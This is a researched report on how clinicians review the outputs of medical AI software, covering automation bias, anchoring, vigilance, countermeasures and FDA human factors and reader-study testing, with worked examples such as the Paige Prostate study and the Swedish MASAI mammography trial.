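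Lack of authority can reduce the benefit of a reviewer's skill. In the earlier example, the device errs in 5% of cases, and the reviewer recognizes 60% of its errors but wrongly changes 2% of its correct outputs. If she can act on her own judgment, 3.9% of results are wrong after review. If the hospital requires a senior doctor's signature for every override, she might decide that a third of her overrides are not worth the trouble. For every 10,000 outputs, she would then correct 200 errors instead of 300 and add about 127 instead of 190. The share of wrong results would rise to 4.3%, although her skill is unchanged.

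Requiring a senior doctor to sign off on overrides of the AI could improve results if most of the overrides the senior doctor stops are mistaken. It is more likely to do harm if the senior doctor is hard to reach, or if junior doctors think that asking will make them look incompetent. But a less skilled reviewer with complete freedom to override may add more errors than she removes, so a hospital should give the most authority to people who have shown they can use it well.

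Reviewers also need time to exercise their authority. Under the rules for Genius, a case counts three times as much toward a cytologist's daily limit if she doubts the digital images and checks the glass slide. If she does this for 20% of cases, she can review at most 142 cases a day instead of 200. The counting rule accounts for the extra work, but a laboratory that still expects 200 cases from her strongly discourages her from disagreeing with the software.

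## Why qualified reviewers accept wrong outputs

A reviewer with good credentials, a clear display, enough time and the authority to object can still approve a wrong output. Qazi and colleagues found that even physicians trained in AI did this. Such automation bias can arise when reviewers use the output as a shortcut, shift their own estimate towards it, search less where the software marks nothing, or stop paying close attention because errors are rare. These often occur together, but a measure that counters one may not affect the others.

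### How reviewers come to miss an error

It is tempting for a reviewer to adopt an AI output instead of judging for herself whenever accepting it is easier than correcting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort or when they viewed AI favorably. The task was not medical, but a medical product can create the same imbalance, for example if a radiologist can accept a drafted finding with one click but has to type a sentence to change it.

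People can take this shortcut even if they don't especially trust computers. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) summarizes an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians advice written by people and labeled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the clinicians less accurate whichever label it carried. Reminding reviewers that software makes mistakes may not be enough, because they also follow wrong advice that they think came from a colleague.

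With anchoring, the reviewer does make a judgment, but the software's answer pulls it. Suppose a pathologist would estimate on her own that 20% of the cells in a sample are tumor cells. The software says 40%, and she settles on 30%. Researchers express this pull as the *weight of advice*:

(final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate) = (30 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.5

A weight of 0 means she ignored the software, and a weight of 1 means she adopted its answer. Even a partial shift can lead to a missed mutation. One method of DNA sequencing requires a sample with at least 25% tumor cells, so if her first estimate was right, the laboratory may now run the test on an unsuitable sample.

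Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured this effect in 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated tumor cell percentages in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI prediction. In a statistical model of their final estimates, their own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI prediction 0.44. The AI's weight was 0.41 without a time limit and 0.48 with a ten-second countdown.

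It is sensible for pathologists to average their estimate with the software's if the two are independent and about equally good. Without the countdown, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they used the AI. But they could not fully disregard its poor predictions, which still changed their estimates, though less than good ones did.

Reviewers of images also have to look where the software has marked nothing, and eye tracking can show whether they do. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists who read mammograms with AI spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. The study included 12 radiologists and 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer, according to HealthDay's *AI support improves breast cancer detection accuracy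 in mammography*.

The same habit is dangerous when the software misses a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a pilot study at the University of Nottingham in which readers' median sensitivity fell by 32 percentage points when the AI wrongly gave the all-clear. Their eyes also fixed on the images less. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, appears to describe the same experiment. Its ten readers worked in the British national screening program and had a median of 14 years' experience.

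Evidence from routine care is less clear. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women in Germany, where two radiologists read each examination. The radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use software that labels some examinations "normal" in the worklist. When they used it, they spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with this label and 30 seconds on unclassified ones. Many of the "normal" examinations were presumably easy, so the difference alone does not show that anyone was careless.

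The software also classified the examinations that radiologists read without it, which allows a more worrying comparison. Among examinations classified as normal, radiologists found about 13 cancers per 100,000 when at least one of them used the software, and 23 per 100,000 when neither did. A label that discouraged searching would produce this pattern. But the figures come from only 20 and 25 cancers, and the radiologists may have chosen the software for different kinds of examination. They also sent almost the same share of these examinations to a group discussion with and without the software (5.2% and 5.1%), which suggests that they were still searching for cancer when they used it.

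Finally, reviewers have little reason to stay alert when errors are rare. If software errs in one output in 200 and a reviewer checks 50 cases a day, she meets an error about once every four working days. If she catches 60% of them, she catches one about every seven working days. Between those catches, every careful check seems unnecessary. If she spends 20 extra seconds on each output, she spends more than an hour for every error she meets, including the ones she misses.

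Vigilance research, which Bainbridge drew on, also finds that people are more likely to miss signals when signals are rarer, according to the review in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a paper on language models. A recent error may restore attention only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a non-clinical study, people oversaw an AI agent that sometimes made mistakes with no outward sign. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small and the paper calls the evidence suggestive, but a reviewer who meets an error every four days sees about 200 correct outputs between errors. Participants were also often highly confident after missing a defect, so a reviewer's sense of having checked carefully is a poor guide to whether they missed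 an error.

### How far experience protects

The best-known experiment on the effect of reviewers' experience is in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

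| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Experience helped, but the very experienced radiologists still gave a wrong rating more than half the time when the AI was wrong. The three groups did almost equally well when the AI was right, so the large differences between them appeared only when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also much more likely to follow the AI when it rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was.

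The size of the effect probably does not carry over to practice, because the AI was simulated and was wrong in 30% of the 40 cases. Dratsch and colleagues also compared cases with right and wrong suggestions, rather than the same cases with and without AI, so some of the difference could arise because the images with wrong suggestions were harder to read.

Software can even make the most skilled reviewers perform worse. In a study by Povyakalo and colleagues, cited by Roy and colleagues, an older generation of mammography software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancers from harmless findings, but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six who were best. Readers who already find most cancers have little to gain from the software's marks, and they can miss more cancers if they start to depend on them.

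Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, asked which radiologists benefit from AI overall. They analyzed 140 radiologists' estimates of the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, made with and without AI predictions. They measured benefit as the reduction in a radiologist's average error, on a scale of 0 to 100.

The benefit of AI varied widely among radiologists. When they judged whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, AI reduced one radiologist's error by 5.6 points and increased another's by 8.9. Across all findings, the half of the radiologists who gained most improved by an average of about 0.5 points, while the other half got worse by about 0.4. Yu and colleagues then used years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools to predict who would gain more. The radiologists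 they expected to benefit more improved by 0.07 points, and those they expected to benefit less improved by 0.09, so these factors did not predict who would gain more.

Skill without AI did not reliably predict the benefit either, contrary to the common idea that AI mainly helps weaker readers. Yu and colleagues show how a statistical error can produce that idea. A radiologist who happens to misjudge an X-ray will usually do better on the same X-ray next time, with or without help. If researchers use the same cases to measure both skill and benefit, that improvement looks like a benefit of AI for weak readers. When Yu and colleagues used separate cases, the association was no longer statistically significant. Good readers did remain good, so a hospital still has reason to prefer them.

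The software's errors mattered more. Radiologists' average error fell by 0.7 points when the software's prediction was within 20 points of the truth, but rose by 17 points when the prediction was off by more than 80. Such large errors were rare, with 371 observations compared with 176,130 for the accurate predictions, so this study comes closer than most to the conditions of AI use in a hospital.

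Newer experiments have more mixed results. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulging arteries) in brain scans, with and without AI. When the AI marked a harmless vessel as a possible aneurysm, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63% without AI. Moderately experienced readers dropped from 60% to 47%, while very experienced readers stayed at 63%. This is the clearest case of experienced readers resisting wrong advice, but it rests on 30 readings per group and covers only false alarms, so it does not show whether the same readers would have found an aneurysm that the AI missed.

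Rosbach and colleagues also reported a low rate, with experts following the AI from the right side of the 25% threshold to the wrong side in 38 of 560 assessments (7%). But the 560 include all the assessments in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate is higher among those in which the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong. If there were 100 of those, experts gave up a right answer in 38% of them. However, everyone worked alone first and with AI two weeks later, and some people would have changed their answers in that time anyway, so the AI may not have caused all 38 changes.

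In that study, reliance on the AI fell modestly with experience, by 0.06 on a scale of 0 to 1 for each step up the four experience categories. Together, these experiments support using experienced reviewers, but a manufacturer cannot treat "more than ten years in practice" as evidence that a reviewer will notice the software's mistakes.

### Rejecting correct advice

Reviewers can also trust software too little. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by several radiology societies, calls this *algorithmic aversion* and discusses it alongside automation bias. According to Rosbach and colleagues, the pathology experts seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the suggestions were right. They crossed the 25% threshold to agree with the AI in only 67 assessments, and 29 of these changes corrected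 a mistake.

Reviewers can reject many alerts without being too distrustful of the software. In the German screening study, the software raised an alert when a radiologist had judged an examination unsuspicious but the software classified it as highly suspicious. Radiologists rejected about half of the 2,233 alerts. Even among the alerts they accepted, only 19% led to a cancer diagnosis, so many of the rejections were probably right. To find the wrong rejections, researchers would have to follow the women whose alerts the radiologists rejected and count the cancers that appeared later.

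A measure of good reliance has to count both accepting wrong outputs and rejecting correct ones, because a reviewer can avoid the first by rejecting everything or the second by accepting everything. Suppose three radiologists each read 1,000 X-rays and then see the software's answers. Each disagrees with the software on 100 X-rays, and of these the radiologist is right on 40 and the software on 60.

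| Radiologist | Right answers given up (of 40) | Wrong answers corrected (of 60) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely changes an answer | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Nearly always changes it | 36 | 54 | 18 |
| Tells good advice from bad | 10 | 45 | 35 |

A test of automation bias alone would rank the first radiologist highest, although she gains almost nothing from the software. A test that counted only corrections would rank the second highest, although the second gives up nearly every right answer when the software disagrees. The third is the best reviewer, but only a test that counted both would rank her highest. All three would still miss the cases in which they and the software made the same mistake, because agreement gives them no reason to look again.

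This may help reconcile the two older studies. An experienced radiologist who distrusts software will keep more of her own answers, including right ones, as in the mammography experiment, and wrong ones. She could therefore benefit no more overall than a novice, as Yu and colleagues found. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI result and the final decision, which is the information needed to tell the three radiologists apart.

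### Countermeasures and their costs

General warnings are easy to add, and *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports that they can reduce how much people adopt a biased AI's mistakes in a fictitious diagnosis task. But like the labeling warnings against overreliance, they do not identify which outputs are wrong, so they could make the second radiologist in the table perform like the first. Changing how reviewers see and respond to outputs can be more selective.

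A reviewer who records her own judgment before seeing the AI output has to search the whole image and cannot anchor on the AI's number. She may still defer to it afterwards. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms with AI and gave reasons for any changes. Some changed a rating because the AI drew attention to something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. Recording a first judgment makes such changes visible but does not ensure that they are improvements.

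Reading a case before seeing the AI's output, without writing anything down, seems to offer limited protection against its errors. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), clinicians received the full patient case before the predictions, and wrong predictions still lowered their accuracy considerably.

The main drawback of hiding the "normal" label is the extra reading time. In the German study, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations with the label and 67 seconds on the others, and about 594 of every 1,000 examinations had it. If they had read these as slowly as the rest, they would have needed about 4.6 more hours per 1,000 examinations. Hiding the label would probably add less time than that, since many of those examinations are easy. It is not yet clear whether the order of reading makes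 enough difference to justify the extra time. According to RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms*, researchers from the 2025 eye-tracking study are now comparing AI that appears immediately with AI that appears on request.

The German software forced a second look with alerts that showed the radiologist the suspicious area and required a decision to accept or reject. Radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts, which led to 541 recalls for further tests and 204 cancer diagnoses. The second radiologist might have found some of these cancers anyway. Examinations with an alert took a median of 99 seconds to read instead of 30, so the 2,233 alerts added very roughly 43 hours of reading, or about 13 minutes per cancer diagnosed. Another 337 women had further tests that found no cancer.

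These alerts protect against the radiologist's mistakes but not the software's, because the software raises no alert when it misses a cancer. A prompt to check for the software's errors has to come from something else, such as the other language models that rated ChatGPT's recommendations in the trial described earlier. It can also come from a disagreement between the software and a judgment the radiologist recorded before seeing its output. If they disagree on 100 of 1,000 X-rays and each second look takes 69 seconds, checking every disagreement takes just under two hours. Accepting an output at the prompt should take as much effort as changing it, since people correct fewer errors when correcting takes more effort than accepting.

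**Showing uncertainty.** A confidence score could help reviewers catch rare errors by showing where errors are more common. Dratsch suggested such scores as a safeguard, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*. The evidence that a score alone protects reviewers is weak. Yu and colleagues showed radiologists probabilities and had them practice with examples, but large errors still misled them. Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians scores from 0 to 100 on a colored bar, and large errors misled them too.

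Uncertainty labels also draw attention away from the other outputs. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and a reviewer normally catches 25 of them. The software now labels 100 outputs "uncertain." She examines these closely and catches 80% of the errors among them, but she checks the rest less carefully and catches only 20% of the errors there. If 30 of the 50 errors are in labeled outputs, she catches 28 in total, three more than before. If only 15 are, she catches 19, six fewer than before. The closer review also takes time, and she may reject correct outputs because of the label, so their benefit is lost.

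**Withholding weak suggestions.** The software can also hide predictions that are likely to be wrong, so that the reviewer cannot copy or anchor on them. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, simulated this with hospital data on outcomes such as death and readmission. Withholding improved overall performance when the AI was better than the clinicians, and estimates of the model's uncertainty helped identify which predictions to withhold. Such simulations generally assume that a clinician who gets no prediction decides as if there were no AI.

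Jabbour and colleagues tested that assumption on 259 clinicians. The clinicians treated simulated patients with severe breathing problems, who could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these. Everyone first worked on three cases without AI. One group then saw all the AI's predictions, while the other saw the message that the model "defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. The results for the conditions that the AI got wrong, with a few correct predictions mixed in, were:

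| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment, among patients without the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment, among patients with the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated almost all of the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. Clinicians may have taken the lack of a prediction about a condition as a sign that the patient did not have it, much as a radiologist might search less where the software marks nothing. Yet they had confirmed in advance that the message did not indicate whether the condition was present, and they had to rate the likelihood of each condition separately.

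The experiment also tested withholding under better conditions than a hospital would offer. Jabbour and colleagues knew the right diagnoses, so they could hide every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the predictions they hid were correct. A real product can only estimate which predictions are wrong, so it will show some of the wrong ones and hide more of the correct ones, and patients will lose the benefit of that good advice.

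Familiarity with decision support software might reduce the problem. When the wrong predictions were hidden, clinicians who had previously used such software were as accurate as they had been without AI, and missed only slightly more treatments. But they were older and more often physicians than the others, and the experiment was too small to separate the effects of familiarity, age and profession. For a disease such as pneumonia, where a missed treatment can do more harm than an unnecessary one, a manufacturer would need to test what its own users do when the software shows no prediction.

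## How reviewer and device are tested together

Experiments on automation bias show how reviewers can fail, but a manufacturer still has to find out how well people review its own product's output. Companies mainly use three kinds of test, each to answer a different question.

| Test | Question | Who takes part | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone test | How often is the software right? | Nobody, because the software processes cases with known answers | The software's accuracy |
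| Human factors validation | Can the intended users carry out the critical tasks without serious errors? | Usually at least 15 people from each user group | A list of errors and their causes |
| Reader study | Do clinicians judge cases better with the software than without it? | Clinicians who judge the same cases both ways | The change in the clinicians' accuracy |

A standalone test measures the software's error rate, *e* in the earlier formula, and a reader study measures how many results are wrong after review. Neither gives the detection rate or the false override rate unless researchers separate the cases the software got right from those it got wrong.

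### Choosing the test

Under FDA's 2025 draft, the choice of test depends on the device's role. Standalone accuracy may matter most for a largely autonomous device. When a person interprets the output and makes the decision, FDA puts more weight on how the user and device perform together as a human-AI team. The manufacturer then tests whether the intended user does at least as well with the device as without it or with another device. For software that helps clinicians interpret medical images, reader studies are typically the main evidence. Some devices need both standalone and team testing.

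FDA's fictional Disease X software shows how a company could test a device without the doctors who would use it. Doctors are supposed to combine the software's result with their own judgment, but the clinical study tests only the model, on the records of 25,000 patients. The software passes if the lower confidence limits are at least 75% for sensitivity and 50% for the share of positive results that are correct. Testing only the model may be reasonable for a screening tool whose positive results lead to an echocardiogram, but the study provides no evidence about whether doctors would notice a false negative.

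A standalone test can also overstate the performance of software that rejects difficult cases. Suppose two programs each receive 100 X-rays that show a collapsed lung. The first rejects 20 as "low quality" and detects 76 of the other 80, for a sensitivity of 95%. The second accepts all 100 and detects 84. If the rejected X-rays were hard to read rather than poor in quality, the first program has left the hardest cases to the doctor. FDA recommends a check that counts every rejected case as an error, which would lower the first program's sensitivity to 76%.

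### Human factors validation step by step

FDA's 2016 guidance describes human factors validation in detail, and the 2026 revision reportedly changed little. The earlier example of software that flags collapsed lungs for emergency doctors can illustrate the steps.

The company first recruits people who represent the intended users, in this case emergency doctors rather than radiologists. Its own employees should not normally take part. Participants should live in the United States, because clinical practice and units of measurement may differ elsewhere. If nurses also respond to the flags, and their knowledge or tasks differ from the doctors', the company needs a separate group of nurses.

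Participants then receive roughly the same training as actual users would. If hospitals will show doctors a ten-minute video, the company cannot give participants a half-day course, because FDA considers a test invalid if its training differs from what users will get. Some time must also pass between training and testing, since people forget what they learn. FDA accepts an hour in some cases and recommends a day or more in others. An emergency doctor might not see a collapsed lung until weeks after the training, so a test on the same afternoon would probably overstate what doctors remember.

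During the test, participants use the final version of the screen and instructions to work through realistic scenarios that include every critical task. Nobody guides them, and the company defines success for each task in advance. The scenarios for a reviewer need to include wrong outputs, because a doctor who sees only correct flags has no error to catch. FDA advises companies to consider rare scenarios if a use error, such as missing a collapse, could cause serious harm.

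Observers record errors, signs of confusion and *close calls*, in which a participant makes a mistake but corrects it before it can do harm. For example, a doctor who dismisses a real collapse and then clicks "undo" has had a close call. Observers should time a task only if speed matters clinically, as it does here. Questions for the knowledge tasks should be open and neutral. "What does it mean if an X-ray has no flag?" is better than "Could an X-ray without a flag still show a collapse?", which suggests the answer.

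An interviewer then asks each participant about every error and close call. Two doctors might both accept a false flag on a skin fold, but for different reasons. One may have only glanced at the outline, while the other studied the image and mistook the fold for the edge of the lung. Hiding the outline at first might help the first doctor but would do little for the second. The interview cannot replace observation, because people may not realize they have made an error.

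The company looks for the cause of each problem, decides whether to change the design, labeling or training, and retests what it has changed. If it proposes more training or a new warning, it must give FDA data showing that this works. FDA does not accept a plan to fix a known, correctable flaw in the next version. If serious errors remain, the company must show that reducing them further is not possible or practical and that the device's benefits outweigh the risk. FDA's 2026 guidance on applications includes examples of what to put in the report, according to Al-Faruque.

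Devices without critical tasks may not need this formal validation. Under FDA's draft on AI devices, the manufacturer can still use a usability test to support its controls for lesser risks. For a complex device, FDA suggests a small clinical study could record how users interpret the outputs and what they do next. It could also reveal problems that a simulation misses.

### What 15 participants can show

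FDA's general minimum is 15 participants for each distinct user group, although some devices may need more. The handbook chapter *What is an appropriate sample size?* notes that other regulators do not specify a number and a well-known study suggests five sessions are enough to find many problems.

If a share *p* of users would make a certain error, the chance of seeing it at least once among *n* participants is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, assuming each participant has one opportunity to make it.

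| Share of users who make the error | Seen with 5 participants | Seen with 15 participants | Seen with 60 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 79% | Over 99% |
| 5% | 23% | 54% | 95% |
| 1% | 5% | 14% | 45% |

A test with 15 participants will probably reveal a button that confuses one doctor in ten, but it has little better than an even chance of revealing a mistake that one doctor in twenty makes. A test with no errors is therefore weak evidence of safety. Even if 18% of users would make a particular error, about one 15-person test in 20 would not show it.

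Even if the company showed each doctor several wrong outputs, its estimate of the detection rate would be rough. If 15 doctors each see two false flags and reject 18 of the 30, the detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 77%. That interval treats the 30 decisions as independent, which they are not, because a careless doctor may accept both flags. The true uncertainty is therefore probably greater. In the first section's example, a reviewer had to detect 38% of errors to break even, and this test could barely rule out a reviewer who did no better than that.

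Human factors validation can show why a doctor accepts a wrong output, which a company needs to know to improve the device. The company needs a study with more decisions to estimate how often doctors accept wrong outputs.

### How a reader study works

In a *multi-reader, multi-case* study, several clinicians judge many cases. The study is *fully crossed* if every reader judges every case both with and without the software. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI* explains that health authorities often expect this design because readers differ from one another and the same reader can judge a case differently on another occasion.

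The two readings may follow each other immediately. In this *sequential* design, a reader records an opinion, sees the software's output and can then change the answer. This suits a device used for a second look, and it records every change the reader makes. However, the reader has looked at the case twice, so some of the improvement might have occurred without the software. A reader who knows the software's output is coming may also search less carefully the first time.

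In a *crossover* design, half the readers start with the software and half without it, and they switch after an interval that gives them time to forget the cases. This design better suits a device that shows its output from the start, but the interval makes it harder to tell why an answer changed, as in the pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues.

Researchers also need a *reference standard*, the best available method of establishing the right answer, such as a biopsy, the patient's later history or the judgment of an expert panel. FDA recommends that readers not see the reference standard and that the people who establish it not see the software's output. A panel that saw the output could adopt the software's mistakes and then count readers who made the same mistakes as correct.

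FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a guidance on software that marks possible abnormalities in radiology images, lists small details that can affect the study's results: when the marks appear, their number, size and shape, and whether readers know which abnormalities the software is designed to mark. A company that redesigns its marks after the study may therefore change how well radiologists review them.

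FDA notes that a study in actual clinical conditions may be impractical when a disease is rare. If 5 in 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, researchers would need about 34,000 women to find 171 cancers. In a fully crossed study, each radiologist would have to read all of the women's mammograms twice. Researchers therefore usually assemble a smaller set of old cases in which the disease is much more common.

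### The study behind Paige Prostate

Paige Prostate was the first AI software that FDA authorized to point pathologists to the area of a prostate biopsy most likely to contain cancer. The pathologist first examines a digital image of the slide and reaches a decision. The software then classifies the slide as suspicious or not, and marks a single point if it is suspicious. According to FDA's record of its decision, the *De Novo Summary (DEN200080)*, the pathologist should not base the final diagnosis solely on this output.

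Innolitics transcribes the full summary, which describes a sequential, fully crossed reader study. Sixteen pathologists, 14 generalists and 2 specialists in this area, examined 527 slides, each from a different patient. Of these, 171 had cancer and 356 did not. The reference standard was the original diagnostic report. For each slide, the pathologists could choose "cancer," "no cancer" or "defer," which meant asking for more stains, further sections of tissue or another opinion.

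The average results per pathologist were:

| | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer slides called "cancer" (of 171) | 129.3 | 137.1 |
| Cancer slides deferred | 23.8 | 28.5 |
| Cancer slides called "no cancer" | 18.0 | 5.4 |
| Benign slides called "cancer" or deferred (of 356) | 41.1 | 37.4 |

The study counted a deferral as a positive answer because it would lead to further checks. On that basis, sensitivity rose by 7.3 percentage points, from 89.5% to 96.8% (95% confidence interval for the increase, 3.9 to 11.4). Specificity rose by 1.1 points, from 88.4% to 89.5%, but this increase was not statistically significant.

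The same data can sound more impressive. MobiHealthNews' *Paige receives FDA De Novo clearance for AI to detect prostate cancer* reports a 70% reduction in false negatives, which matches the fall from 18.0 missed cancers to 5.4, and a 24% reduction in false positives. The 24% figure appears to count only benign slides that pathologists called "cancer," which fell from 8.2 to 6.3. If deferrals are also counted, as in FDA's analysis, the reduction is about 9%.

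Most of the benefit came from cases that pathologists deferred rather than diagnosed as cancer. After seeing the output, the average pathologist corrected 13.3 missed cancers, changing 10.6 of them to "defer" and only 2.7 to "cancer." Deferring is still valuable because further tests could confirm the cancer. But the pathologists could not order those tests during the study, so the study does not show how many patients would have received the right diagnosis.

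The increase in sensitivity varied between pathologists, from 0.6 to 24.0 points. Two generalists who had missed about a quarter of the cancers without the software accounted for 37% of the total gain. Excluding them, the average increase would have been 5.3 points. On benign slides, the 16 pathologists together gave a net 60 more correct answers with the software, and 49 of those came from one generalist. Both specialists did slightly worse on benign slides with the software, but two people are too few to say much about specialists.

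This variation explains why the confidence interval is so wide. The 16 pathologists made 2,736 assessments of cancer slides in each condition, but assessments by the same pathologist resemble one another, and so do assessments of the same slide. If every assessment were independent, the interval for the increase in sensitivity would run from about 6.3 to 8.4 points. The actual interval is more than three times as wide, and a company could not narrow it much by having the same few pathologists read more slides.

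Some pathologists changed a correct answer after seeing the output. On the cancer slides, the 16 pathologists did this 12 times and made 213 corrections. On the benign slides, they did it 96 times and made 156 corrections. Most of the 96 were changes to "defer," which would lead to an unnecessary check rather than a false diagnosis of cancer.

The summary does not separate the results by whether the software was right, so it allows only a rough estimate of how often pathologists rejected false marks. In its standalone test, the software wrongly marked 6% of benign slides. At that rate, it would have marked about 21 of the 356 benign slides in the reader study, and the average pathologist might have judged about 19 of those correctly at first. The average pathologist changed six correct answers on benign slides to wrong ones. If false marks caused all six changes, the average pathologist gave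 up a correct answer on almost a third of the slides where a false mark contradicted it. This is only an illustration, because some of the changes may have had other causes and the falsely marked slides may have been harder than average. But it shows how a small average improvement in specificity could hide a substantial problem with false marks.

FDA warned that the benefit for patients would probably be "substantially lower" than 7.3%. A prostate biopsy often includes 12 to 14 samples, and many patients with cancer have it in several of them. The average pathologist missed 10.5% of cancer slides without help. If a patient has cancer on two slides and the misses are independent, the pathologist would miss both only 1.1% of the time. The software matters most for a patient whose only sign of cancer is a tiny tumor on one slide. When FDA announced the authorization, it also noted that the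 study had not evaluated the effect on patients' final diagnoses.

### Whether the results carry over to practice

The pathologists in the Paige study may not represent those who will use the software. They were board-certified, had trained on the system and had agreed to take part in research. A hospital could have newer staff who learned to use the software from a busy colleague. The two generalists with low initial sensitivity show that even a small group can include very different readers, so the average may not apply to a given hospital's pathologists. FDA's draft recommends analyzing results by the user's skill level "when relevant," and this analysis seems essential for a device that relies on a reviewer.

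The selection of slides could also make the software look more or less useful than in practice. Researchers chose small tumors for about half the cancer slides, which gave the software more opportunities to help. They also excluded slides that were hard to interpret because of blurring, folds or other defects. The company attributed false marks in the standalone test partly to blurring and similar defects, so the exclusion may have removed some of the slides on which the software was most likely to mislead a pathologist.

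A high proportion of diseased slides in a study can change how much readers trust the software. In the reader study, 32% of slides showed cancer. If the software was as accurate as in its standalone test, about 88% of its marks were on slides with cancer. In a laboratory where only 10% of slides show cancer, the figure would be about 64%. Pathologists there would see many more false marks for each correct one, and might start to dismiss marks that the study's pathologists would have examined carefully. Readers may also search harder when they expect cancer on a third of slides rather than a tenth.

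Readers in a study rarely face the time pressure of ordinary work. A pathologist who spends an extra minute on a difficult research slide does not keep a surgeon waiting, and a mistake does not harm a patient. Readers may also take the prescribed first look more seriously when researchers record their answers.

As with the heatmap test described earlier, a manufacturer could make its reader study more informative by including more wrong outputs and reporting the responses to them separately. But readers who see many wrong outputs may become more suspicious than they would be in practice. To limit this, the manufacturer could spread the wrong outputs over several sessions and mix them with many correct ones, though this would take more of the readers' time.

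### A randomized trial of mammography

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested AI during actual breast screening in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, the software's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and the software marked suspicious findings for them, according to Lund University.

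The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a screening that did not detect them and before the next one is due. Measuring this rate captures errors that a reader study can miss, because a cancer that both the software and the radiologist overlook may be found only when the woman develops symptoms. However, some interval cancers grow quickly after a screening, so not all of them were overlooked.

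The final results appeared in January 2026. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial tested whether AI-supported screening was *non-inferior*, meaning that it did not increase the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper end was just within the 20% limit, so the trial showed non-inferiority but did not show that AI reduced interval cancers. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) overstates the result by describing the 12% difference as a reduction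 that AI achieved.

The other results are more clearly favorable. Sensitivity rose by a statistically significant amount, and specificity did not change. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44% and that screening detected 29% more cancers without more false positives. Its headline is wrong about interval cancers, which were slightly fewer with AI. These findings are good evidence that the Swedish arrangement can save radiologists' time without making screening noticeably worse.

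They are less informative about the individual reviewer. The AI group differed from the other group in both the number of readings and the help radiologists received, so the trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from the marks. It also does not show how often radiologists found cancers that the software had missed. A hospital could not assume the same results if it used the marks without the risk scores, or if it had only one radiologist read each mammogram before introducing AI.

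### How rarely trials measure patient outcomes

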